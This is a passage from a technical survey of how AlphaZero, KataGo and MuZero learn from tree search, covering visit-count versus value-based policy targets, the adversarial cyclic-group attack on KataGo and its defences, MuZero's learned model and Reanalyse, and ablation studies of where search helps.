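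They therefore stored the search's mean values instead of its visit counts. Their objective is the expected result when the policy chooses one move and searches choose all the others. Training adjusts each move's score by p(a) · (Q(a) − Q̄), where Q̄ is the policy-weighted average of the mean values.

The three-move position from the previous section shows the difference. Moves A, B and C had priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and mean values of about 0.26, 0.50 and 0.45. The visit-count label gave C no push, but the value-based pushes are −0.055 for A, +0.045 for B and +0.010 for C. If training continued on the same values, B would eventually get all the probability and the policy would stop exploring.

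In the games that Soemers and colleagues tested, value-trained policies were at least as strong as those trained on visit counts, and significantly stronger in some games. The value-trained policies also concentrated their probability on fewer moves. But the push on a move is proportional to p(a), so when a good move has a very low probability, that probability rises very slowly. If C's prior were 0.001, its push would be about 0.0001.

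Soemers and colleagues ran into this problem in Yavalath, where a player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. Their policies first learned to avoid lines of three. When training later added a feature for winning lines, the policy already gave those moves almost no probability, so it barely learned from the new feature. Visit-count labels don't have this weakness, because the push π − p stays large when a search contradicts a confident network. The final method trains one policy on visit counts and learns value-based corrections on top of it.

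KataGo has also begun to keep more of each search. Version 1.16.0, released in April 2025, records data that could train a network to predict the value of each move. According to the KataGo training log, this data is for future research.

### Visit counts as a compromise

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, give visit counts a firmer justification. They show that the counts approximate the policy y that maximizes

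Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(p, y), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

N is the number of simulations, |A| the number of legal moves and c the exploration constant. The first term rewards moves with high mean values. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y departs from the network's prior p, so the second term penalizes large changes.

At the optimum, Q(a) + λ · p(a)/y(a) is the same for every move. AlphaZero's selection formula pushes the search towards this state by keeping the moves' total scores roughly equal. DeepMind designed the formula by hand, without this objective in mind.

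As simulations accumulate, λ shrinks and the search relies less on the prior. With the mean values of the three-move position, the optimum gives B about 50% after 10 simulations, 69% after 100 and 90% after 1,600. The prior's influence fades so slowly that even after 1,600 simulations, A still gets 6% and C gets 4%, although C is much better than A.

The optimum never has a lower average mean value than the prior, because leaving the prior unchanged incurs no penalty. So if the mean values are accurate, training on the exact optimum improves the policy. Visit counts only approximate the optimum. Grill and colleagues prove that if one visit is added to every move's count, no move's share of the visits differs from its share in the optimum by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). The proof assumes that every prior is above zero and that the optimum stays fixed during the search. With three moves and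 100 simulations, the bound is 0.02. With Go's 362 moves, it is 0.18 at 1,600 simulations and 0.88 at 50, which guarantees almost nothing.

A very short search can make the policy worse. If the three-move search stops after two simulations, both go to A because of its high prior. The label then assigns all the probability to A, the worst move, and the policy's average value falls from 0.35 to 0.26. Grill and colleagues computed the optimum directly and used it in place of visit counts. Their version outperformed AlphaZero's algorithm on Atari games and continuous control tasks, and its performance dropped much less when simulations were few.

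Danihelka and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, changed how the search picks moves at the root, so that improvement is guaranteed even with two simulations. Their programs, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, work as follows:

1. Add a random number g(a), drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to log p(a) for every move. The move with the highest total is then an exact random draw from the network's policy.
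2. Keep the few moves with the highest totals and spend the simulations only on them, dropping the weaker half at intervals.
3. Play the remaining move with the highest g(a) + log p(a) + σ(Q(a)), where σ is an increasing function.

Another move can replace the move originally drawn at random only if its Q is at least as high, so on average the chosen move is worth at least as much as one drawn from the network alone. The proof assumes that each Q is the move's true value under the current policy, so with a learned value network the guarantee is only approximate. For the training label, the programs adjust the prior by the values found and use an estimate of the position's overall value for unvisited moves, so a move the search had no time for doesn't lose all its probability.

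### The cyclic-group attack

These arguments for improvement all depend on accurate values. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found a class of positions in which KataGo's values are badly wrong. The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. The adversary could not read KataGo's weights, but its search could query KataGo's network to predict replies. It started from random weights and played increasingly strong opponents, moving through later versions of KataGo and then to versions that used more search.

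The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. Wang and colleagues added a rule that blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, which learned a different strategy. It makes a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it typically estimates its probability of winning at over 99% until about one move before the capture.

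| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 games |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits per move and about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness. A Go expert on the team also learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

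More search helps only gradually because the search evaluates future positions with the same network. Averaging these evaluations doesn't remove the error, because KataGo overrates the ring in position after position. The search finds the danger only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. A training label made from a shorter search would contain the same mistake.

### Testing the missing-data explanation

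In a comment on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu proposed that KataGo's training games contained too few rings. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. AlphaZero-style self-play is also poor at finding unusual late positions because, as Trudeau and Bowling note, it picks moves at random only near the start of a game.

Wu also suggested that the network had instead learned to count a group's *liberties* by passing running totals from stone to stone. Liberties are the empty points next to a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. Running totals work for a branching group, but around a ring they can circulate and count the same liberties repeatedly. A correct method would be harder to learn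 and would rarely help in training.

Tests on edited positions support the idea that the ring itself causes the error. When Wu broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activity was similar up to layer 25 and then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26.

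Adding the missing data tested this more directly. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with the attack under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, Wu reported that the network's move and value predictions had changed dramatically for many such positions. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. The training had changed the same channels in layer 26 in much the same way as breaking the ring does. Lack of data was therefore at least part of the cause.

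Self-play may also preserve an error when a ring does appear. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates the ring as safe, the attacking side is unlikely to try to capture it. The ring then survives, and the game's result seems to confirm the error.

### Defences that hold only against known attacks

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the defended KataGo, and the adversary began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new adversaries against each.

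| Program | Defence | New cyclic adversary's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | some training games start from ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more training of the same kind | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| Retrained KataGo | nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
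| New transformer program | different network architecture | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks need more computation and succeed less often. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But in the nine-round experiment, the final adversary needed only 26% as much computation as the program it attacked. That program beat all the earlier adversaries but still failed against rings of a slightly different size, position or interior. Human players find these variants about equally easy to defend against.

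The rarity of rings explains how the error arose, but doesn't fully explain why the error persisted after training on many examples. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu notes that rings combine with other features of a position in an enormous number of ways. Ordinary races to capture are just as varied, but self-play covers them well, and what the network learns from them doesn't seem to carry over to rings. Training on labels from some ring positions corrects the network's evaluations of similar positions but leaves many others wrong.

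The transformer result weakens the part of Wu's explanation about convolution. In a transformer, distant points on the board can exchange information directly, yet the transformer program was vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays itself may never have to correct a mistake both sides share. Architecture may still make some difference. *ResTNet* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But it was tested against the existing adversary, which KataGo's seeded training had also defeated, rather than a new one trained to beat the combined network.

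Tseng and colleagues also found an error with a different cause. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the *superko* rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture. The adversary using this attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. Wu notes that the same shape is fairly common in normal games, where superko almost never matters, and that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule does. The network had seen many examples of the shape and generalized too far from them. Search fixes this error more easily because the blunder shows up within two or three moves.

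The KataGo project released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began switching self-play to transformer networks in August. These are stronger and more efficient than their predecessors, but the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that changing the architecture alone will remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks or against many different opponents.

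## MuZero: learning from search through a learned model

AlphaZero and KataGo search with the real rules of the game. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, keeps AlphaZero's search and training loop but replaces the rules with a neural network that learns from play. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set records for the mean and median score on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games. But the learned model adds a source of error, because the search can reach positions that the real game would never produce and use the results to make training labels.

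Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that AlphaZero's tree search uses the rules of the game to determine the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and detect the end of the game. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root, where it can query the real game. Deeper in the tree, its search may put a stone on an occupied point or continue after one side has won. Illegal moves never occur in the training games, so the network soon gives them almost no probability. Training also teaches it to keep predicting the same result once a game is over. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* using Gomoku, a game of five in a row, and found that the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end.

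### Encoder, dynamics and prediction

MuZero's network has three parts, which train together:

- The *representation function* h, or encoder, turns the observations so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). In Atari games its input is the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions.
- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
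- The *prediction function* f gives a policy and a value for any hidden state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

A search calls the encoder once, on the current observation, and then calls g and f each time it adds a node, so everything below the root is a prediction built on earlier predictions. Because Atari games give points along the way, the search also adds up predicted rewards, and it estimates the return from a simulated line of three actions as r¹ + γr² + γ²r³ + γ³v³. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

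Many earlier models predicted the next screen image, which used much of the network's capacity on details such as the background. MuZero's hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of rewards, policies and values, so it doesn't need to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

### One training example

As MuZero plays, it stores each observation, action and reward, together with two results of the search at that step: the visit shares at the root, π, and the root's mean value, ν. A training example starts at some stored step t. The encoder processes the observations up to t, and f predicts a policy and a value. The dynamics function then receives the action that the agent really took next, and predicts a reward and a new hidden state, from which f makes its next predictions. This continues for five steps, without any new observations. The loss compares the predictions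 for each step with the record of the same step in real play:

l = Σ lᵖ(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) + Σ lᵛ(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + Σ lʳ(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the observed reward and z is the value target. The policy and value sums run from k = 0 to 5, and the reward sum runs from 1 to 5, so one example contains 17 comparisons. MuZero omits the reward sum for board games, which have no rewards before the end.

An error at the fifth step changes the weights of all three functions, because the training signal passes back through the whole chain. Search results therefore train the model as well as the policy. The hidden state after three imagined moves must let f predict the policy that a full search found at the real position three moves later.

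In board games, z is the final result, as in AlphaZero. An Atari game can last half an hour, so there MuZero uses the next ten rewards and then bootstraps from a search:

z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γ⁹u_{t+10} + γ¹⁰ν_{t+10}, with γ = 0.997

| Target | Part from real play | Part from search in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | the reward received | none |
| Value in board games | the final result | none |
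| Value in Atari games | ten rewards | the search value ten steps later |
| Policy | the observations from which the search started | the visit shares |

### How a model error reaches the weights

Suppose that in a game of Ms. Pac-Man the ten discounted rewards add up to 3 and the search value after them is 20. Since γ¹⁰ is about 0.97, the value target is 22.4. If the dynamics function fails to predict that a ghost is about to catch the player, and the correct search value was 15, then the target should have been 17.6, so nearly all of the search's error has entered the target. Training then raises the network's value estimate, which later searches use at the ends of their imagined lines. Real rewards counteract the error, because once the ghost catches the player, the missing points lower the targets for the steps just before.

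The same mistake can also lead the search to spend most of its visits on the move that runs into the ghost. The visit shares become the policy label, which includes no observed quantity that could correct it. The label improves only when a later search uses a better model or better values. In board games, this is the only direct way a model error affects the weights. A model error can also affect them indirectly, because the search picks the moves and so influences which results the network learns from.

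In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) found that the hidden states MuZero imagines can diverge from its encodings of the real observations, and warned that this could make planning unstable. Guei and colleagues trained an extra network to turn hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few steps but blurred by the twentieth. In Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Pong blurred or disappeared, and accuracy fell sharply beyond the five steps used in training.

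How much these errors matter depends on the game. In Go, they went in both directions and partly cancelled when the search averaged them. MuZero's search kept improving with more search time, just as well as AlphaZero's did with the real rules, even at 100 times the search time used in training. In Atari games, the gains stopped at about 100 simulations. In Guei and colleagues' tests, which used smaller networks, thousands of simulations worsened play in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man.

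### Reanalyse: new searches from old observations

A stored search result reflects the network that guided the search, so it becomes outdated as the network improves. *Reanalyse* searches again from stored observations with the newest weights and uses the results as new training labels, without the agent taking any further action. The same observation can therefore get several labels over the course of training, whereas ordinary experience replay reuses the original one.

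In the 2019 version, fresh searches supplied the policy target in 80% of updates. After 200 million frames of play, its median score across the Atari games was 731%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. The best previous method with that amount of data reached 431%. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) raised the share of reanalysed data to 99.5%, cut the play to 20 million frames, and reports a median of 127%, still above the human tester's score.

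When the share is 100%, the program learns entirely from recordings. This version, MuZero Unplugged, trained on recordings of another agent playing 46 Atari games and equalled or beat that agent in 44 of them. On the same recordings, a network trained to copy the recorded actions reached a median normalized score of 54%, while one trained on search results reached 203%. Both played without search, so the difference came from what they had learned in their weights.

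Reanalyse can't revise every part of a label equally:

- Policy targets depend only on the state where the search starts, so a new search replaces them completely.
- Reward targets stay as recorded. If an action never occurs in the data, the network has no reward to learn for it.
- Value targets in Atari games combine five recorded rewards with a new estimate from a recent copy of the network. The rewards followed from the decisions of an older policy, which may have been worse than the current one.

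Training directly on the new search value removed the outdated rewards but lowered the median from 127% to 115% in the 20-million-frame setting. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that relying on the network's own estimates too early causes more bias than using rewards from an old policy.

### Models that only need to get values right

MuZero's model is an example of *value equivalence*, a principle that Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out formally. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

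T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state under π. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only an exact description of the environment is left.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker condition, that each policy in the set must have the same value function in the model as in the real environment. Many inaccurate models meet this condition, even when the set contains every policy. For example, one model of a grid world moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid does not allow, but its values were all correct. If the set includes every deterministic policy, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment.

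MuZero's training does not guarantee this. Under simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that its loss limits the model's value error for only one policy, the one that collected the data. In the maze fork example, suppose the rewards are 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right, and the agent has always gone left. A model that correctly predicts 0.2 for the left is properly value equivalent for that agent's policy, whatever it predicts for the right. If it predicts 1.5 for the right, the search sends the agent there, and the real reward of 0.9 corrects the model. If it predicts 0.1, the search keeps sending the agent left and the mistake remains. Acting on the search therefore tends to test the model's overestimates in the real environment but can leave its underestimates uncorrected. Grimm and colleagues also trained MuZero's model on value functions saved from earlier policies, which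 improved results on Atari games by a small but significant amount.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found another problem, which affects models that sample one of several possible futures. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or one worth 1. A perfect model samples each state half the time, so its sample differs from the actual outcome half the time, and its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an error of 0.25, so the wrong model gets the lower loss. The original MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics function is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values one step ahead, even in a random environment.

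*VPFlow* (2026) provides further experimental support for the principle. It compared two kinds of model in a maze navigation task. Over 16 imagined steps, a model trained to predict values had much larger errors in its hidden states than one trained to predict the states themselves, but its value errors were smaller and the agent reached its goal.

### How accurate is MuZero's model?

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic. They compared the discounted sum of rewards that the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the real sum.

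They first evaluated the policy that had collected each agent's training data. The errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily as the horizon lengthened, even though no horizon exceeded the number of steps used in training (ten, or five in Breakout). So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

Next they tested the model on every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. Unlikely sequences might simply be harder to predict, perhaps because more of them end in a crash. A third test suggests that the training data matter too. He and colleagues saved each agent at several points in training and used every saved model to evaluate every saved policy. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole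 and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies that the same agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

A model that misjudges better policies should be of limited use for finding them. He et al. tested this by running tree searches in the learned model and in the true one, both with MuZero's policy prior and with a uniform prior over actions. They replaced the value network with random playouts to isolate the model's contribution.

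| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some extent, but far worse than with the true model | beats the policy alone, by much less than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | beats the policy alone, by much less than with the true model |
| Breakout | fails completely | does not beat the policy alone |

This is a harder test than MuZero's normal search. The playouts ran for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, with a model trained on ten, whereas MuZero calls its value network as soon as it reaches a new node. The results show that the model can't replace real experience over long horizons, but they are weaker evidence about the short searches that produce MuZero's training labels. The environments are also small. MuZero's results in Go show that a learned model can support deep search when the game's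 dynamics are regular and training data are plentiful.

He et al. speculate that MuZero may succeed largely because learning a model helps the network represent policies and values better internally. An earlier result from MuZero Unplugged fits this idea. When agents chose actions by looking only one step ahead, those trained to predict five steps had a median score of 159%, compared with 105% for those trained to predict one.

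### What the policy prior protects and what it prevents

Replacing the policy prior with a uniform one hurt planning much more in the learned model than in the true one, except in Breakout. With the true model, extra simulations soon made up for the change, but with the learned model they did not. He et al. conclude that in MuZero the prior both directs the search to promising moves and keeps it where the model is accurate. The prior learns to match the agent's behaviour, and the model is most accurate for actions the agent often takes.

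They checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. Compared with searches using a uniform prior, searches using the policy prior distributed their visits more like that prior, and the model made smaller value errors along the action sequences they simulated. According to the analysis in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, however, the prior's influence weakens as simulations accumulate, so a very long search relies more on the model's values for action sequences that training has barely covered. This may be one reason thousands of simulations hurt MuZero in some Atari games.

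The drawback of this protection is that a good action with a low prior can stay neglected, as in AlphaZero. In MuZero, the model then also gets little data about the action, so its predictions for that action stay inaccurate. AlphaZero's exploration noise can correct the neglect within the search, because the search uses the game's actual rules to work out where a move leads. In MuZero, extra visits to the action rely on the model's inaccurate predictions, so the agent usually has to take the action in the environment to discover that it is good. In Atari games, MuZero encourages this by choosing each action at random according to its share of the search visits, although it makes the choice less random as training goes on.

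Reanalyse can't solve the problem this way because it never acts. Schrittwieser and colleagues encountered this in 2021 when they trained MuZero Unplugged on recordings of simulated robots. With continuous movements, the search can consider only a sample of actions drawn from the policy. Early in training, the policy was unlikely to sample the recorded actions, so the search could not evaluate them and the policy could not learn them. They solved it by adding the recorded action to every search and giving it a prior of 25%.

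Acting at random is not always enough either. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where a player must complete a long series of steps before scoring any points, the original MuZero averaged 0 points after 20 billion frames, while human testers averaged 4,753. If play never reaches a reward, the model learns to predict none, so a search through that model won't find any.

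## MuZero with search removed from training or from play

MuZero uses tree search to make the policy labels for training, to choose the actions that generate its training experience, and to choose moves in play after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these three uses on and off separately in a 2020 study, which is still the most direct test of which uses of search matter. In six of their eight tasks, a network trained with search lost at most about an eighth of its score when it played without searching.

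### Eight tasks and five versions of the agent

The tasks included two Atari games, Ms. Pacman and Hero, and Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes. The strategic tasks were 9 × 9 Go against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In the last three tasks, the agent controlled a simulated body. It had to swing a two-part pendulum upright in Acrobot, with almost no reward until it succeeded, run in Cheetah and stand up in Humanoid. Searches used 10 to 150 simulations, depending on the task.

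Hamrick and colleagues trained five versions of MuZero:

- *One-Step* makes its labels by looking one action ahead and acts without search. It is nearly model-free.
- *Learn* makes its labels with a full search, but the policy network chooses every action.
- *Data* uses a full search to choose actions during training, but makes its labels by looking one action ahead.
- *Learn+Data* uses full search for both purposes and plays without search after training.
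- *Learn+Data+Eval* is ordinary MuZero, which also searches in play.

On a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is full MuZero, One-Step had a median score of 46.7%. Using search only to produce training labels raised the median to 68.5%, and using it only to collect data raised it to 66.7%. Using it for both gave 90.3%, close to the 88.5% expected from adding the separate gains. Using search in play as well accounted for the remaining 9.7 points.

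| Task | Both uses in training (Learn+Data) | Search for data only (Data) | Search for labels only (Learn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3% | 109.4% | 91.9% |
| Minipacman | 96.8% | 104.9% | 67.6% |
| Cheetah | 94.8% | 75.7% | 88.8% |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5% | 57.7% | 46.0% |
| Sokoban | 88.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Humanoid | 87.7% | 86.2% | 77.3% |
| 9 × 9 Go | 55.5% | 34.5% | 48.8% |
| Acrobot | 32.6% | 27.7% | −0.1% |

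Results varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. In Sokoban, the Data agent learned nothing, even though a full search chose all its training moves. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves later, which may be hard to learn from labels that cover only one action ahead. The pattern was reversed in Acrobot, where using search to compute the training labels was useless unless search also chose the actions. The model was part of the problem, since the Learn agent began to earn rewards when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct observations.

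Search during play mattered most in Acrobot and Go. Without it, Acrobot's median score fell from 620 to 203, and the share of Go games won against Pachi fell from 72% to 40%. In Sokoban, the share of unsolved puzzles rose from 3% to 15%, although the loss looks small in the table.

The gain from search can be small at the end of training even if it was larger earlier. In Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played consistently better with search than with its policy alone throughout training.

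### How deep and how long to search

Hamrick and colleagues next limited the depth of the search that produced labels and chose actions during training, then measured how well the resulting network played without search. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, where deeper trees helped, trees only two steps deep produced reasonably strong policies. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the policy worse.

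A two-step search can be effective because it ends each line with a value estimate. If the value function has already learned to rate a position as bad, the search can detect a threat much further than two steps ahead. Over many rounds of training, information about distant consequences can travel back through the value function a few steps at a time.

Simplifying the search also did little harm. In one test, the program used MuZero's selection formula only at the root and sampled all later actions from the policy network. This affected results only in Go. *Muesli* (2021) supports the view that Atari games don't require deep search. Its agent matched MuZero's Atari results using one-step estimates from a learned model, but the paper left further work to do in Go and continuous control.

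The number of simulations in training mattered more than their depth. Policies generally improved with more simulations, but in many tasks too many made them worse. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per decision were enough to learn well.

Hamrick and colleagues then gave finished agents more search than they had used in training, on every task except Go. With 625 simulations per move, the agents' median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with their usual budgets. Scores improved slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban but fell on Minipacman. In tests by Guei and colleagues, performance began to decline only after thousands of simulations.

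Hamrick and colleagues tested whether errors in the learned model were limiting search by replacing the model with the real simulator. Scores rose by a median of only about 2 points over the baseline. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations. Some of that gain was unfair, because the simulator contains information the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

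Two recent papers also suggest that a better model often adds little. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared two learned models, one with about eight times the prediction error of the other, and found no measurable difference in the rewards from planning with them. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) cites experiments in which looking further ahead to compute value targets brought diminishing gains, even with perfect dynamics.

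### Why breadth-first search failed

The clearest evidence of a problem outside the model came from breadth-first search, which tries every action at the root, then every action from each of the resulting states, and so on. Hamrick and colleagues used a version that ignores the policy prior, passes the highest value it finds back up the tree instead of an average as in MuZero, and then takes the action with the highest value. Any amount of this search caused a catastrophic drop in performance, whether it used the learned model or the real simulator.

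Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to examine the result of each. The agent then takes the action that leads to the best-looking position. With the simulator, the positions and rewards are exact, and only the value estimates are learned. Yet the agent played much worse than its policy network did alone, so the value estimates must have been misleading.

Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the value function and the policy prior. The value function learns from states the agent reaches, mostly through actions its policy favours. States that follow unlikely actions rarely appear in training, so their value estimates can be very inaccurate. MuZero's usual search hides the problem because the prior steers it away from those actions, while breadth-first search examines all of them.

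An invented position shows how damaging this can be. A good action has a true value of 0.8, and the policy gives it a probability of 0.96. Four bad actions each have a true value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.01. The value function is exact for the good action, but its estimate for each bad one has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. In about half of such positions, at least one bad action will look better than the good one and breadth-first search will make a mistake, compared with 4% for the policy alone. With an exploration constant of 1.25, AlphaGo Zero's selection formula would choose the good action in every simulation of a 25-simulation search, because the bonus for each bad one never exceeds about 0.06.

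Breadth-first search both drops the prior and takes the maximum, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Taking the maximum makes errors worse because it favours the state whose value the network overestimates most. He and colleagues ran searches without the prior that used random playouts instead of a value network, and these still worked well in the true model of Cart Pole. The tasks differ, but the contrast fits the explanation that breadth-first search failed because of learned values.

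*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same weakness in more recent agents. A value function trained on one policy's actions becomes unreliable once the search moves far from that policy.

### When a planner collects the data

The mismatch can also build up during training. TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots, chooses its actions by planning through a learned model. It also trains a policy network to pick the actions that its value function rates highest. The network doesn't imitate the planner, so the planner affects it mainly by collecting the experience it trains on, roughly as in the Data version of MuZero.

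*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this arrangement makes the value function's estimates far too high in complex tasks. They were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot with 4 action dimensions, but 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36 and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61.

The paper's explanation is that good planning can keep a bad value estimate from being corrected. Its example is a small graph with two end states, one of which the value function overrates. From a starting point on the left, planning reveals the true rewards, so the agent correctly goes to the better end. It never visits the overrated end, so no experience corrects the error. From a starting point on the right, the same error then leads the agent to the worse end, even with planning. A policy that followed the value function without planning would have gone to the overrated end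 at once and discovered the error.

Lin and colleagues fixed much of this by training the policy to stay close to the planner's stored actions, which substantially improved performance, especially on the humanoid tasks. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) also addresses the gap between planner and policy, by training the network to imitate the planner. Both methods combine using search to collect data with a form of learning from the search results. This fits Hamrick and colleagues' finding that the two work better together than either does alone.

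Using search to collect data can be very effective even when search doesn't produce the training labels, provided the program is selective about when to use it. *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) trained robot-control agents that plan only while collecting experience and are tested with the policy network alone. Before following a plan, the agent repeatedly simulates both the plan and the policy's own sequence of actions. It accepts the plan only if the predicted gain is more than twice the standard deviation of the return from the policy's sequence.

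On three difficult manipulation tasks, the policy network had an average success rate of 8% when trained without the planner, 32% when the agent always followed the planner during training, and 53% with the full method. The full method also rewards exploration early in training, but training with an exploration bonus and no planner gave only 6%. All of these tests used the policy alone, so the planner can only have helped through training.

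### Generalization to new mazes

People often justify planning by its flexibility, since an agent with a good model should work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Hamrick and colleagues tested this in Minipacman by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 randomly generated mazes and then running them on new ones. The new mazes included some from the same generator and the game's standard hand-made maze.

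Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they fell sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, and scores did not start to fall until 3,125 simulations. But even with perfect knowledge of the game's dynamics, scores levelled off well below those of an agent trained directly on the test mazes. The search still relied on a policy and value function that had learned from too few mazes.

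Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search won't generalize well if the policy and value function guiding it don't, and that if they do generalize, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this dilemma in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They trained agents on recordings of random movement in 5 to 40 maze layouts, then asked them to reach chosen points in new layouts. The model-free policies failed, although all of them could reach 100% success on a single fixed layout. A planner with a learned model succeeded even after training on five layouts.

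This planner has no policy network or value function. It searches for actions that bring the predicted hidden state close to the model's encoding of the goal. Only the model and its encoding have to generalize, but someone has to supply the goal, and distance from it has to be a useful guide. Sobal and colleagues tested only simple navigation, and planning made evaluation about 100 times slower. In a two-room environment with plenty of good data, the planner reached its goal 79.6% of the time, while the model-free methods reached it between 86% and 100% of the time.

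The range of training levels matters for MuZero too. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) tested it on Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels, and found that planning improved results on unseen levels. Extra losses that trained the model to capture more about its observations helped a great deal with 100 or more training levels but barely with 10. Hamrick and colleagues' maze results therefore show the limits of one kind of model and a small set of mazes, not of planning in general.

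### Where search in play still helps

Hamrick and colleagues trained each agent on one task for a large, fixed number of steps. Most of the tasks were deterministic and let the agent observe nearly everything relevant. By the end of training, the network had learned much of what it could from search, so search added little during play. Their results are less informative about agents that are still learning, or that face a goal their policy has never trained for.

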